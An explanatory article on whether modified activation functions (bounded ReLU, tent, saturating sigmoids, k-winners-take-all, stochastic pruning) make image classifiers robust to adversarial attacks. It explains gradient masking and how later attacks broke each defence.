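# Activation Functions and Adversarial Robustness: Modified Nonlinearities as Defences and in Certification

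## How do adversarial attacks work, and where does the activation function come in?

An activation function is the nonlinear operation that a neural network applies between its linear layers. Adversarial robustness is how well a network keeps giving the right answer when someone slightly alters its input to make it fail. Researchers have often tried to increase robustness by replacing the activation function. Nearly all of that work concerns image classifiers, and most of it uses the same public sets of labelled images: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (tiny colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes).

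### Layers, activations and slopes

A linear layer takes a list of numbers x and computes z = Wx + b, where training sets the weights W and the offsets b. Each entry of z is one neuron's pre-activation. The activation function σ then acts on each entry separately, and the results become the input to the next linear layer. Without σ, the stacked layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer, as *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) explains.

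The table lists six activations that come up repeatedly. In it, s(z) is the sigmoid, Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and φ(z) is the standard normal density.

| Activation | Formula σ(z) | Slope σ'(z) | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | max(0, z) | 0 for z < 0, 1 for z > 0 | 0 or 1 |
| Sigmoid | s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) | s(z)(1 − s(z)) | 0 to 0.25 |
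| Tanh | (e^z − e^(−z)) / (e^z + e^(−z)) | 1 − tanh²(z) | 0 to 1 |
| Softplus | ln(1 + e^z) | s(z) | 0 to 1 |
| SiLU | z·s(z) | s(z) + z·s(z)(1 − s(z)) | about −0.10 to 1.10 |
| GELU | z·Φ(z) | Φ(z) + z·φ(z) | about −0.13 to 1.13 |

Sigmoid and tanh saturate, meaning they flatten out at both ends. Softplus, SiLU and GELU are ReLU with the corner rounded off, and *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021) groups them together for that reason.

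The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z_i into probabilities p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j), which add up to 1. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability.

### What counts as an adversarial example

An adversarial example for a correctly classified image x is another valid image x' that lies within a distance ε of x but that the network labels wrongly. The two most common distances are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single value in the image, so an ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, so an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few pixels or spread it thinly over many.

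The most common size limit is ε = 8/255 in ℓ∞. Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A limit of 8/255, or about 0.031, therefore lets the attacker raise or lower every red, green and blue value by up to 8 steps, and a person will struggle to tell the altered image from the original. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 colour values, so a perturbation that uses the full allowance on each one has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74.

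The distance and ε are part of the threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may do. Most of the literature assumes a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and knows how the defence works. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) justify this assumption with a principle from cryptography, that it isn't reasonable to expect a defence's design to stay secret. They concede that real attackers don't stay within ℓ∞ balls, but justify the convention on the grounds that a network that fails this narrow test will almost certainly fail wider ones.

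### The standard attacks

Most attacks start from the gradient of the loss. The loss L measures how wrong the network's answer is. It is usually the cross-entropy, which is −log of the probability the network gives to the correct class. The gradient of L with respect to the image, ∇ₓL, lists how fast the loss would rise for a small increase in each pixel's value, with the other pixels held fixed.

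The **fast gradient sign method** (FGSM) takes one step of the maximum allowed size in the direction the gradient indicates:

x' = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and explained why such small steps do so much damage. If a neuron has n inputs with weights of average size m, then moving each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the pre-activation by εmn. With 3,072 inputs, weights of 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the shift is nearly 1, although no input has visibly changed.

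Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. ReLU is linear on each side of zero, and people who train sigmoid networks try to keep the neurons in the steep, nearly straight middle of the curve, where training is easier. On that view, a more strongly nonlinear activation should help. Later work casts doubt on the strict version of this argument. A ReLU network is linear in pieces, with a new piece starting wherever a neuron switches on or off, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version tends to cross more pieces than a path in a random direction. The network therefore does not behave as a single linear function along the FGSM path, even though the attack works.

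**Projected gradient descent** (PGD) repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size α, and after each step pulls the image back inside the allowed ball (the operation Π below):

x^(t+1) = Π( x^t + α · sign(∇ₓL(x^t)) )

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already published nearly the same procedure in *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), under the name "basic iterative method" (also called IFGSM). The main difference is that PGD usually starts from a random point in the ball.

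The **Carlini-Wagner attack** searches for the smallest perturbation δ that makes the network predict a chosen target class. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) minimises ‖δ‖² + c·f(x + δ), where f is positive until the target class has the highest logit, and finds a suitable constant c by bisection. The attack computes f from the logits instead of the softmax output, a choice that becomes important below.

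**AutoAttack**, introduced by Croce and Hein (2020) in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, is a fixed bundle of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss built from ratios of logit differences, which doesn't change when all the logits are scaled up. The third attack, FAB, looks for small perturbations that cross the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the network up to 5,000 times. When Croce and Hein ran the bundle on more than 50 published models, 13 lost over ten percentage points of their reported robustness. AutoAttack was still a popular benchmark in 2026.

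The best-tested defence uses these attacks during training. Adversarial training, in the form given by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, solves a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which PGD approximates for each training image with label y. The outer minimisation trains the weights θ on the attacked images in the ordinary way. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked it at ε = 0.031 in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, and it still kept 47% accuracy, while most of the other defences they examined fell to 9% or less.

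### The slope multiplies everything

A network small enough to compute by hand shows what the activation does to an attack. Let an "image" have two pixels, x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.25. The first layer has two neurons:

z₁ = 2x₁ − x₂ = 0.75
z₂ = x₁ − 3x₂ = −0.25

The second layer computes a score F = σ(z₁) − 10σ(z₂), and the network is right whenever F is positive. With ReLU, F = 0.75 − 0 = 0.75, so it is right here. The chain rule gives the gradient of F:

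∂F/∂x₁ = σ'(z₁)·2 − 10·σ'(z₂)·1
∂F/∂x₂ = σ'(z₁)·(−1) − 10·σ'(z₂)·(−3)

Every term contains a slope σ'. In a deeper network, every path from a pixel to the output has one such factor per layer. For ReLU, σ'(z₁) = 1 and σ'(z₂) = 0, so the gradient is (2, −1) and the second neuron contributes nothing to it.

To push F down, an attacker using FGSM with ε = 0.1 follows the gradient by lowering x₁ and raising x₂. This gives (0.4, 0.35) and F = 0.45, so the attack fails. At the opposite corner of the allowed square, (0.6, 0.15), z₁ = 1.05 and z₂ = 0.15. The second neuron is now active, so F = 1.05 − 1.5 = −0.45 and the network misclassifies the input. FGSM misses this adversarial example because the second neuron has zero slope at the starting point, so the gradient there doesn't reflect that neuron's effect. PGD started from the original image ends up in the same wrong corner as FGSM. A random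 starting point in the square activates the second neuron about one time in eleven, and following the gradient from there leads to the adversarial example, which is why PGD uses random starts.

The activation function's slope matters in two ways. The slopes across the whole set of allowed inputs determine how far a perturbation can spread through the network. (The largest slope feeds into the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the network can stretch the distance between two inputs.) The slopes at the points where an attacker computes a gradient determine what the attacker learns. Changing the activation can therefore affect what the attacker learns without reducing how far a perturbation can spread.

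Saturation is a more extreme case. At a pre-activation of 10, a sigmoid neuron has a slope of about 0.000045. Judging by the gradient, if the neuron has a weight of 200 on some pixel, lowering that pixel by 0.1 should change the output by about 0.0009. In fact, the pre-activation falls to −10 and the output drops from almost 1 to almost 0. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, took this further with a staircase function that rounds its input up to the next multiple of 1/255. Its slope is zero almost everywhere, but at a larger scale it looks like a straight diagonal line. Adding it anywhere in a fragile network makes the gradients vanish but leaves the network about as fragile as before.

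### Gradient masking and how attackers get around it

This is a form of gradient masking, in which a defence makes the gradients useless to the attacker but does not remove the adversarial examples. The term goes back to *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016).

Masking can happen without any unusual activation in the hidden layers. If the softmax gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that a computer will round it to zero. Defensive distillation, an early defence, masked gradients in this way and cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) traced the effect to very large softmax inputs in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. Scaling those inputs back down, along with two other small changes, made a standard attack work again.

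A more general remedy is the surrogate gradient, the slope of a well-behaved stand-in function used where the true slope is zero, undefined or hard to compute. In Athalye and colleagues' version, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), the attacker runs the real network forwards and uses the stand-in only to compute the gradient backwards. In the two-pixel network, softplus is a natural stand-in for ReLU. Its slopes at 0.75 and −0.25 are 0.68 and 0.44, which makes the surrogate gradient roughly (−3.0, 12.5). Both signs have flipped, so one FGSM step now goes to (0.6, 0.15), which the real ReLU network misclassifies. Athalye and colleagues found masking in seven of the nine defences they studied from one 2018 conference. With BPDA and related methods, they broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

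The attacker can also avoid using the defended network's gradients. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the adversarial example on a different network trained for the same task, then tries it on the defended one. This often works because networks trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes.

All of these can be used in an adaptive attack, which is an attack designed for a particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which their inventors had already evaluated with adaptive attacks. They concluded that designing such attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test, so a new activation function that has withstood only AutoAttack may still fail against an adaptive attack.

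Athalye and colleagues list the usual warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack such as FGSM succeeds more often than an iterative one such as PGD.
- Black-box attacks, including transfer attacks, beat white-box attacks, even though a white-box attacker has strictly more information.
- An attack with no size limit fails to reach 100% success. (It could always turn the picture plain grey.)
- Random sampling inside the ball finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks missed.
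- Raising ε doesn't raise the attack's success rate.

*Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) shows how large the discrepancies can get. One CIFAR-10 network, adversarially trained with FGSM alone, scored 73% against FGSM at 8/255 and 0% against PGD. Another, trained with PGD, declined gradually as one would hope, scoring 35% against FGSM, 29.5% against PGD and 27.5% against AutoAttack. Judged on FGSM alone, the first network would look twice as robust as the second. Athalye and colleagues say that the list of warning signs may not catch every case, so the absence of these signs is weaker evidence than their presence.

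### Robust accuracy and certified accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a specific attack with a set perturbation size. It is an upper estimate of the true figure, because a stronger attack might lower it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation up to that size changes the answer. It is a lower bound on the true figure. Gradient masking can't inflate it, because the proof covers every perturbation up to that size, including those that a gradient-based attack would miss.

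The two-pixel network shows both kinds of gap. At ε = 0.05, z₂ can rise no higher than −0.05, so the second neuron stays off and F stays at or above 0.6, which proves the network safe. At ε = 0.08 the network is still safe, since F never falls below 0.29, but a simple proof that bounds each neuron separately can't certify it. Such a proof combines the lowest possible z₁ (0.51) with the highest possible z₂ (0.07), which no single input produces together, and gets a worst case of −0.19. At ε = 0.1 the network is unsafe, but FGSM fails to find an adversarial example.

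Methods for real networks tighten such bounds, often by enclosing each activation between two straight lines (a linear relaxation), so the activation's shape affects what anyone can prove as well as what an attacker can find. Carlini and colleagues point out that even a perfect certificate covers only the images that were checked, not new ones.

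## Do bounded, saturating or discontinuous activations stop attacks?

Bounded, saturating and discontinuous activations mostly don't stop attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued in 2014 that networks are fragile because they are too linear. If so, replacing ReLU with something more strongly nonlinear might be a simple remedy, and several groups tried it between 2016 and 2019. Some capped a neuron's output, some pushed neurons onto the flat parts of the curve, and some made the output jump. Their papers report large gains in robust accuracy, but where other researchers tried a better attack, the gains almost or entirely disappeared.

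### Capping the output

Kurakin and colleagues tried several replacements for ReLU in 2016, using Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. Tanh keeps every output between −1 and 1. ReLU6, or min(max(0, z), 6), matches ReLU up to 6 and is flat from there on. A third function, ReluDecay, rises and then sinks back towards zero:

σ(z) = max(0, z) / (1 + β·max(0, z)²)

Its peak is at z = 1/√β. With β = 0.1, the output never exceeds about 1.6, which it reaches at z ≈ 3.2.

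They trained each network on adversarial examples from a one-step attack that pushes an image towards the class with the lowest probability. They then tested it on that attack and on an iterative version. The table gives accuracy in per cent and ε in units of 1/255.

| Activation | Clean images | One-step, ε = 16 | Iterative, ε = 2 | Iterative, ε = 4 | Iterative, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
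| ReLU | 77.5 | 74.5 | 30.2 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| ReLU6 | 77.7 | 74.0 | 39.8 | 13.7 | 1.9 |
| ReluDecay, β = 0.1 | 75.3 | 64.8 | 47.0 | 25.8 | 2.4 |
| Tanh | 74.5 | 61.9 | 35.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |

Kurakin and colleagues concluded that such activations could serve as an additional defence against iterative attacks. Their results support this only for very small perturbations. ReluDecay helps at ε = 2 and ε = 4, but by ε = 16 every network's accuracy is close to zero. Against the basic iterative method, which raises the loss on the correct class, tanh and this version of ReluDecay did worse than ReLU at every perturbation size tested.

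Changing the activation also did little to stop transfer attacks. Of the basic-iterative examples that fooled one ReLU network, 46% also fooled a second ReLU copy, and 45% fooled a copy with ELU, which equals z for positive z and e^z − 1 for negative z.

The capped ReLU got a more specific justification from Zantedeschi, Nicolae and Rawat (2017), in *Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks*. Their bounded ReLU is

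σ(z) = min(max(0, z), t)

with t = 1 in the experiments. They reasoned that a small perturbation grows as it passes from layer to layer, because nothing limits how large a ReLU output can get, and that a cap would stop the growth. They backed this with two bounds on how far a perturbation Δx can move the network's output F:

ReLU: ‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ M‖Δx‖
Bounded ReLU: ‖F(x) − F(x + Δx)‖ ≤ t‖**1**‖

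Here M is the product of the layers' Lipschitz constants and **1** is a vector of ones. The second bound doesn't depend on the weights, which Zantedeschi and colleagues count as its main advantage. But it doesn't depend on Δx either, and only limits each output's change to t. That is the neuron's entire range, so a change that large can easily change the answer. Below the cap, bounded ReLU has the same slope as ReLU, so a small perturbation can grow just as fast.

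Their own results were mixed. On MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.1, the cap raised the accuracy of a plain convolutional network from 73.9% to 87.7%, but lowered that of a network with a shortcut connection between layers from 61.9% to 58.5%. The full defence also trained the network on images with added Gaussian noise. Adding the cap to this training lowered accuracy from 74.0% to 69.6% against FGSM with minimal perturbations, although it slightly raised the average perturbation needed to fool the network.

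Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, rebuilt the defence from its description, since they couldn't get the code, and ran their standard ℓ2 attack on it without modification. It succeeded on every image. The more informative figure is the average size of the perturbation it needed:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 2.04 | 0.56 |
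| Bounded ReLU | 2.14 | 0.58 |
| ReLU with noise training | 2.66 | 0.66 |
| Bounded ReLU with noise training | 2.58 | 0.67 |

Bounded ReLU's cap alone makes the attacker's perturbation 4 or 5% larger. Training with noise increases it more, and adding the cap to noise training makes almost no difference. The attack didn't have to be adapted to the activation. Bounded ReLU doesn't hide the gradient well from an iterative attack or make the network much more robust.

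### Responding only to familiar values

A different line of thought starts from what ReLU does with extreme inputs. The larger the pre-activation, the larger the output, even if no training image ever produced a value like it. Zhao and Griffin (2016), in *Suppressing the Unusual*, looked at the values inside LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, as it processed MNIST digits. The values of each feature formed roughly a bell curve. Images of pure noise tended to produce values well outside it, yet the network still classified them as digits with about 99% confidence. They proposed activations that respond to ordinary values and suppress unusual ones in both directions:

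Radial basis function: σ(z) = e^(−z²)
Mirrored ReLU: σ(z) = max(0, 1 − |z|)

That is a sensible idea for noise images, but the argument for adversarial examples is weaker. Zhao and Griffin noted that both functions have small slopes far from the centre, so the gradient of the output with respect to the image should also be small. They inferred that an attacker would need a large perturbation. But, as with saturated sigmoids, a small slope at one point does not mean the output stays flat nearby. A mirrored ReLU neuron at z = 1.01 has zero output and zero slope, but its output rises to 0.49 if z falls by 0.5.

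Under a one-step attack of size 0.25 on MNIST, the best mirrored-ReLU network had an error rate of 7.3%, compared with 93.4% for the plain network. On CIFAR-10 at 0.03, close to the usual limit, the error rates were 38.8% and 88.5%. These error rates don't isolate the effect of the activation, because the mirrored-ReLU networks also had a new loss function, a different output layer and extra training on noisy images, and Zhao and Griffin found the noise training very effective. A one-step attack is also a weak test of an activation with flat parts.

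Rozsa and Boult (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness by Reducing Open Space Risk via Tent Activations*, proposed nearly the same function with an adjustable width:

σ(z) = max(0, δ − |z|)

With δ = 1, this "tent" is the mirrored ReLU. The network learns δ during training, and a penalty on δ narrows the tent so that the neuron responds to a smaller range of values.

Rozsa and Boult's reasoning comes from work on how classifiers should treat inputs unlike their training data. "Open space" is the region beyond a set distance from every training example, and open space risk compares a function's total response there with its total response over a ball that contains the known examples. They proved that this risk is unbounded for ReLU and other standard activations that never decrease, and bounded for the tent.

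Rozsa and Boult argued that an adversarial image is in open space, even though it is very close to a real image, because it is far from the training examples of the class that the network wrongly assigns to it. They also showed that PGD increases the size of the pre-activations in the top layers of a ReLU network, which gives the idea some support. But a tent neuron that stays inside its range still has a slope of 1 or −1, so it is as sensitive there as an active ReLU neuron.

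Their main claim for CIFAR-10 was an average accuracy of 73.5% over six attacks, against 41.8% for adversarial training, but the individual results vary widely. The table gives the results for a large residual network at ε = 0.032, alongside those for transfer attacks computed on an ordinary ReLU network. DeepFool repeatedly treats the network as linear and steps towards the nearest decision boundary.

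| Attack | Size limit | Adversarial training, white-box | Tent, white-box | Tent, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean images) | – | 86.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| FGSM | yes | 65.0 | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Basic iterative | yes | 51.6 | 84.7 | 83.9 |
| PGD | yes | 51.6 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| DeepFool | no | 9.8 | 83.4 | 85.1 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 | no | 17.9 | 23.7 | 84.9 |
| Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ | yes | 54.9 | 81.2 | 84.8 |

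This table contains three of the warning signs of gradient masking. FGSM lowers accuracy more than PGD does, and transferred FGSM and PGD examples lower it more than white-box ones. Both gaps are only about a percentage point on CIFAR-10, but the second is much wider on MNIST, where the best tent network kept 87.6% accuracy against white-box FGSM and 73.9% against FGSM examples from another network. The third sign is that DeepFool leaves 83.4% of the images correctly classified, even though the size of its perturbations is not limited. The attack's settings may be partly responsible, because DeepFool also leaves some images correctly classified by the adversarially trained network.

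The effect of narrowing the tent is also suspicious. When Rozsa and Boult raised the penalty on δ from 0.001 to 0.004, accuracy against PGD rose from 23% to 85%, while clean accuracy fell by less than three points. Narrower tents leave more neurons with zero slope, so the attack may have been losing its gradient. Rozsa and Boult took their attacks from a standard software library, mostly with the default settings, and didn't try a surrogate gradient, such as the slope of a wider tent. The 73.5% is therefore weak evidence of robustness.

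### Training neurons to saturate

Nayebi and Ganguli (2017), in *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, kept the activation function unchanged and trained the network to use the flat regions that sigmoid neurons already have. They took the idea from dendrites, the branched structures through which biological neurons receive their inputs. Parts of a dendrite behave like switches, so only tens or hundreds of inputs can add up linearly, whereas the standard explanation of FGSM depends on thousands of tiny changes adding up linearly.

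Their method adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ · Σ over layers l and neurons i of φ_c(z_i^l)

The function φ_c(z) is the distance from the pre-activation z to the nearest flat part of the activation. For ReLU it is max(0, z), so the penalty pushes pre-activations towards zero or below. For the sigmoid, Nayebi and Ganguli used the slope s(z)(1 − s(z)) instead. They started with λ = 0 and raised it during training.

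On MNIST, with FGSM at ε = 0.25, the penalty raised a sigmoid network's accuracy from 0% under ordinary training to 94.4%, and a convolutional ReLU network's from 5.6% to 98.5%. Adversarial training of the same networks gave 81.7% and 83.8%. The penalty barely changed clean accuracy, and Nayebi and Ganguli reported that networks trained with it also withstood iterative attacks.

Brendel and Bethge (2017) replied within weeks in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*. They trained their own saturated networks and examined the gradients. In the sigmoid network, more than 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network.

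The cause is the way computers store numbers. A sigmoid neuron with z = 20 has a true output of 0.999999998, but single-precision arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits, rounds that to 1. The computed slope is then 1 × (1 − 1) = 0, which removes the contribution to the gradient of every path through that neuron. Even if no slope is zero, the product of several tiny ones can be too small to store.

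FGSM then adds ε · sign(0), which is zero. For 97.9% of the images, every entry of the gradient was zero, so the "attacked" image was identical to the original. The measured accuracy under attack was therefore mostly accuracy on clean images.

Brendel and Bethge fixed this by multiplying the pre-activations by a smaller gain, but only while computing the gradient. In the example above, a gain of 0.25 turns z = 20 into z = 5. The output changes only from 1 to 0.993, but the slope is now 0.0066, which a computer can easily store. The attacker computes the FGSM step on this scaled network and then gives the resulting image to the original one. In the saturated ReLU network, the saturation was in the softmax, so they scaled down the last layer instead.

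| Saturated network | Clean images | Ordinary FGSM | FGSM with stabilised gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 97.2 | 96.6 | 1.7 |
| ReLU | 98.1 | 98.0 | 8.4 |

Brendel and Bethge didn't have Nayebi and Ganguli's code, so they couldn't be certain that the original networks would fail in the same way. But their result shows that a network trained with the same penalty can appear nearly as robust as the originals and have almost no real robustness.

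Saturation may even make a neuron more sensitive between the flat regions of its activation function. One way to saturate a sigmoid is to give it large weights, and Nayebi and Ganguli found that their trained weights did spread over a larger range. Larger weights move ordinary images further onto the flat regions, but they also make the curve between those regions steeper, so a perturbation that moves a neuron there has a larger effect.

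### k-winners-take-all

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to mask gradients deliberately, whereas the proposals discussed so far do so by accident, if at all. They argued that since nobody had eliminated adversarial examples without losing accuracy, it might be better to make them hard to find, or "evasive rather than eliminated".

Their activation, k-WTA for short, acts on a whole layer at once. For a layer with N pre-activations z₁, ..., z_N,

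σ(z)_j = z_j if z_j is among the k largest values in the layer, and 0 otherwise.

Layers differ in size, so a single k wouldn't suit them all. Xiao and colleagues fixed a sparsity ratio γ and set k = ⌊γN⌋, the whole-number part of γN. In a convolutional layer, they kept the k largest values across all positions and channels together. Their best results came from γ = 0.1, which keeps the top tenth. Small ratios make training slow, so when they trained without adversarial examples, they began at γ = 0.2 and lowered it by 0.005 every two passes through the data.

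#### A five-neuron example

In this example, a layer has five neurons and γ = 0.4, so k = 2. The next layer computes a score F = y₁ + 3y₂ − 3y₃ from the outputs y, and the network is right whenever F is positive.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activations before | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.20 | −0.30 | |
| k-WTA outputs before | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.46 |
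| Pre-activations after | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.20 | −0.30 | |
| k-WTA outputs after | 0.90 | 0 | 0.52 | 0 | 0 | −0.66 |

Two pre-activations have moved by 0.01 each, which is enough for neuron 3 to overtake neuron 2. The score has dropped by 3.12, and the network now gives the wrong answer. With ReLU, the same change would have lowered F from 0.93 to 0.87.

The gradient doesn't reveal this drop. At the starting point, the gradient of F with respect to the five pre-activations is (1, 3, 0, 0, 0), so an attacker would expect the change to lower F by 0.03, about a hundredth of the true drop. The entry for neuron 3 is zero because that neuron isn't a winner at that point.

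#### The argument for discontinuity

Xiao and colleagues call the set of winners the activation pattern. While the pattern stays the same, the network is linear. When it changes, one column of the next layer's weight matrix replaces another in the sum, and the output jumps. The jump can be large because the two columns may be unrelated. It also tends to grow as γ shrinks, because the neurons swapped at the cutoff then have larger values.

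They proved that for a layer with random weights, the pattern changes with high probability once the input moves far enough in any direction except straight towards or away from zero, and that the required distance shrinks as the layer gets wider. Almost any small step from an image should therefore cross a discontinuity in a wide network.

Training also follows gradients, but Xiao and colleagues argue that it still works because different training images activate mostly different sets of neurons. A small change in the weights changes which neurons are active for only a few images at a time, so the loss summed over all the images still changes fairly smoothly. An attacker gets no such smoothing because the attack uses the loss on only one image.

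They also considered surrogate gradients but expected these to fail. They knew of no smooth function close enough to k-WTA, and even if one existed, the attacker would have to use it in every layer, so its errors would build up.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, a k-WTA network with ordinary training kept 13.1% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 0% for the ReLU version. With adversarial training, k-WTA scored 50.7% and ReLU 43.6%, although k-WTA had lower clean accuracy (78.9% versus 83.5%). The same pattern held for two other kinds of adversarial training and for two other architectures.

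Xiao and colleagues checked for one of the warning signs of gradient masking. They trained a second k-WTA network and transferred adversarial examples from it to the first. With ordinary training, the first network kept 71.2% accuracy on these examples, far more than under their white-box attacks. They took this as a sign that the network was not just masking its gradients.

#### How the defence failed

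Tramèr and colleagues weren't convinced by the transfer test. Two networks with the same architecture but different random starting weights can be very different internally. They note that even the best transfer attacks typically succeed less than half the time, so these attacks can do little to disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy. They thought the biggest gap was the lack of any attack that queries the defended network directly and uses only its scores or final answers. Xiao and colleagues had also run their attacks for just 20 to 40 steps, without restarts.

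Running PGD for 400 steps did not fix the problem. The loss jumped up and down, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by luck. Tramèr and colleagues then plotted the gap between the score of the correct class and that of its nearest rival along a random direction from a clean image. The gap stayed roughly constant over short stretches and jumped abruptly between them, all within a change of 0.1% to the input. The gradient at any point describes only the plateau around that point, so it gives almost no guidance for a full-sized step.

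Their solution was to average. At each step they drew M = 20,000 random perturbations in pairs, δ and −δ, from a normal distribution with standard deviation 8/255. They added up the loss gradients at all the perturbed images:

g(x) ∝ Σ over pairs of [ ∇ₓL(x + δ) + ∇ₓL(x − δ) ]

The peculiarities of individual plateaus cancel out, and what remains is the general direction in which the loss rises.

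The five-neuron layer shows why this works. Suppose the random perturbations shift each pre-activation independently by about 0.05. Neuron 2 is then larger than neuron 3 about 56% of the time, which gives a gradient of (1, 3, 0, 0, 0). Otherwise neuron 3 is larger, which gives (1, 0, −3, 0, 0). The average is roughly (1, 1.7, −1.3, 0, 0), which now includes neuron 3 with the correct sign. An attacker who follows this gradient will lower neuron 2 and raise neuron 3 until neuron 3 is larger. The attacker doesn't need a smooth approximation of k-WTA, so the difficulty of finding one doesn't protect the network.

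Tramèr and colleagues ran the attack for 100 steps at ε = 8/255 on the k-WTA networks that Xiao and colleagues had released. Accuracy fell from the claimed 13.1% to 0% for the network with ordinary training, and from 50.0% (50.7% in one version of Xiao and colleagues' paper) to 0.16% for the adversarially trained network. The attack is slow because it computes two million gradients per image, but this doesn't make the networks robust, since the adversarial examples exist however long they take to find.

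#### Why adversarial training got worse

The second result is more damaging because k-WTA cancelled the benefit of adversarial training. The adversarially trained k-WTA network had almost no robustness, while Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained ReLU network had held up well under strong attacks at about the same ε.

Adversarial training works only as well as the attack that generates its training images. Xiao and colleagues used PGD with eight iterations, which usually finds something close to the worst case on a ReLU network. On a k-WTA network, it moves among plateaus and ends at an image that isn't especially hard, so the network trains on images little harder than randomly perturbed ones. The tests also used PGD, which failed for the same reason, so they didn't reveal the weakness.

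Tramèr and colleagues found that combining a defence with adversarial training gave less robustness than adversarial training alone for several of the thirteen defences they broke. In principle, one could train a k-WTA network against the averaged attack instead of PGD, but each step of the inner attack would need 20,000 gradients rather than one, making training impractically slow.

#### Local competition

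A local winner-take-all layer divides its neurons into small groups and keeps only the largest value in each. Like k-WTA, the function is discontinuous. It is older than k-WTA, and its inventors wanted to stop networks from forgetting old tasks while learning new ones. Xiao and colleagues found it weaker than their k-WTA at the same sparsity. On CIFAR-10, it reached 3.7% robust accuracy with ordinary training and 46.6% with adversarial training.

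Those numbers come from the same attacks that overestimated k-WTA's robustness by 50 percentage points, so they are not reliable evidence that local competition helps. The same doubt applies to any activation whose output jumps, including quantised activations, which round their outputs to a few levels, and JumpReLU, which stays at zero until its input passes a threshold.

### Switching neurons off at random

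Randomness is another way to make gradients unreliable. Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, left ReLU in place but switched off a random selection of its outputs each time the network ran. In a layer with outputs h₁, ..., h_N, their method picks neuron j with probability

p_j = |h_j| / Σ_k |h_k|

It makes r such draws, putting each neuron back after it comes up. Neurons that never come up are set to zero. The rest are scaled up:

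h_j → h_j / (1 − (1 − p_j)^r)

The denominator is the probability that neuron j is drawn at least once, so each neuron's average output stays the same. If a layer has outputs 5, 3 and 2, and r = 2, the neurons survive with probabilities 0.75, 0.51 and 0.36, and the outputs of those that survive are scaled up to about 6.7, 5.9 and 5.6. The method works on an already trained network because large outputs usually survive. Dropout, a standard training technique, switches neurons off regardless of the size of their outputs, and Dhillon and colleagues found that it gave little protection.

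Dhillon and colleagues justified the randomness with game theory. If attacker and defender play a zero-sum game, the best strategy for each is generally a random mixture of moves, as in rock-paper-scissors. But not every random mixture is a good one. Theirs keeps each neuron's average output unchanged, so on average the pruned network behaves much like the original, which is fragile. They also observed that the pruned network performs similarly to the unpruned one when they averaged its outputs over enough runs.

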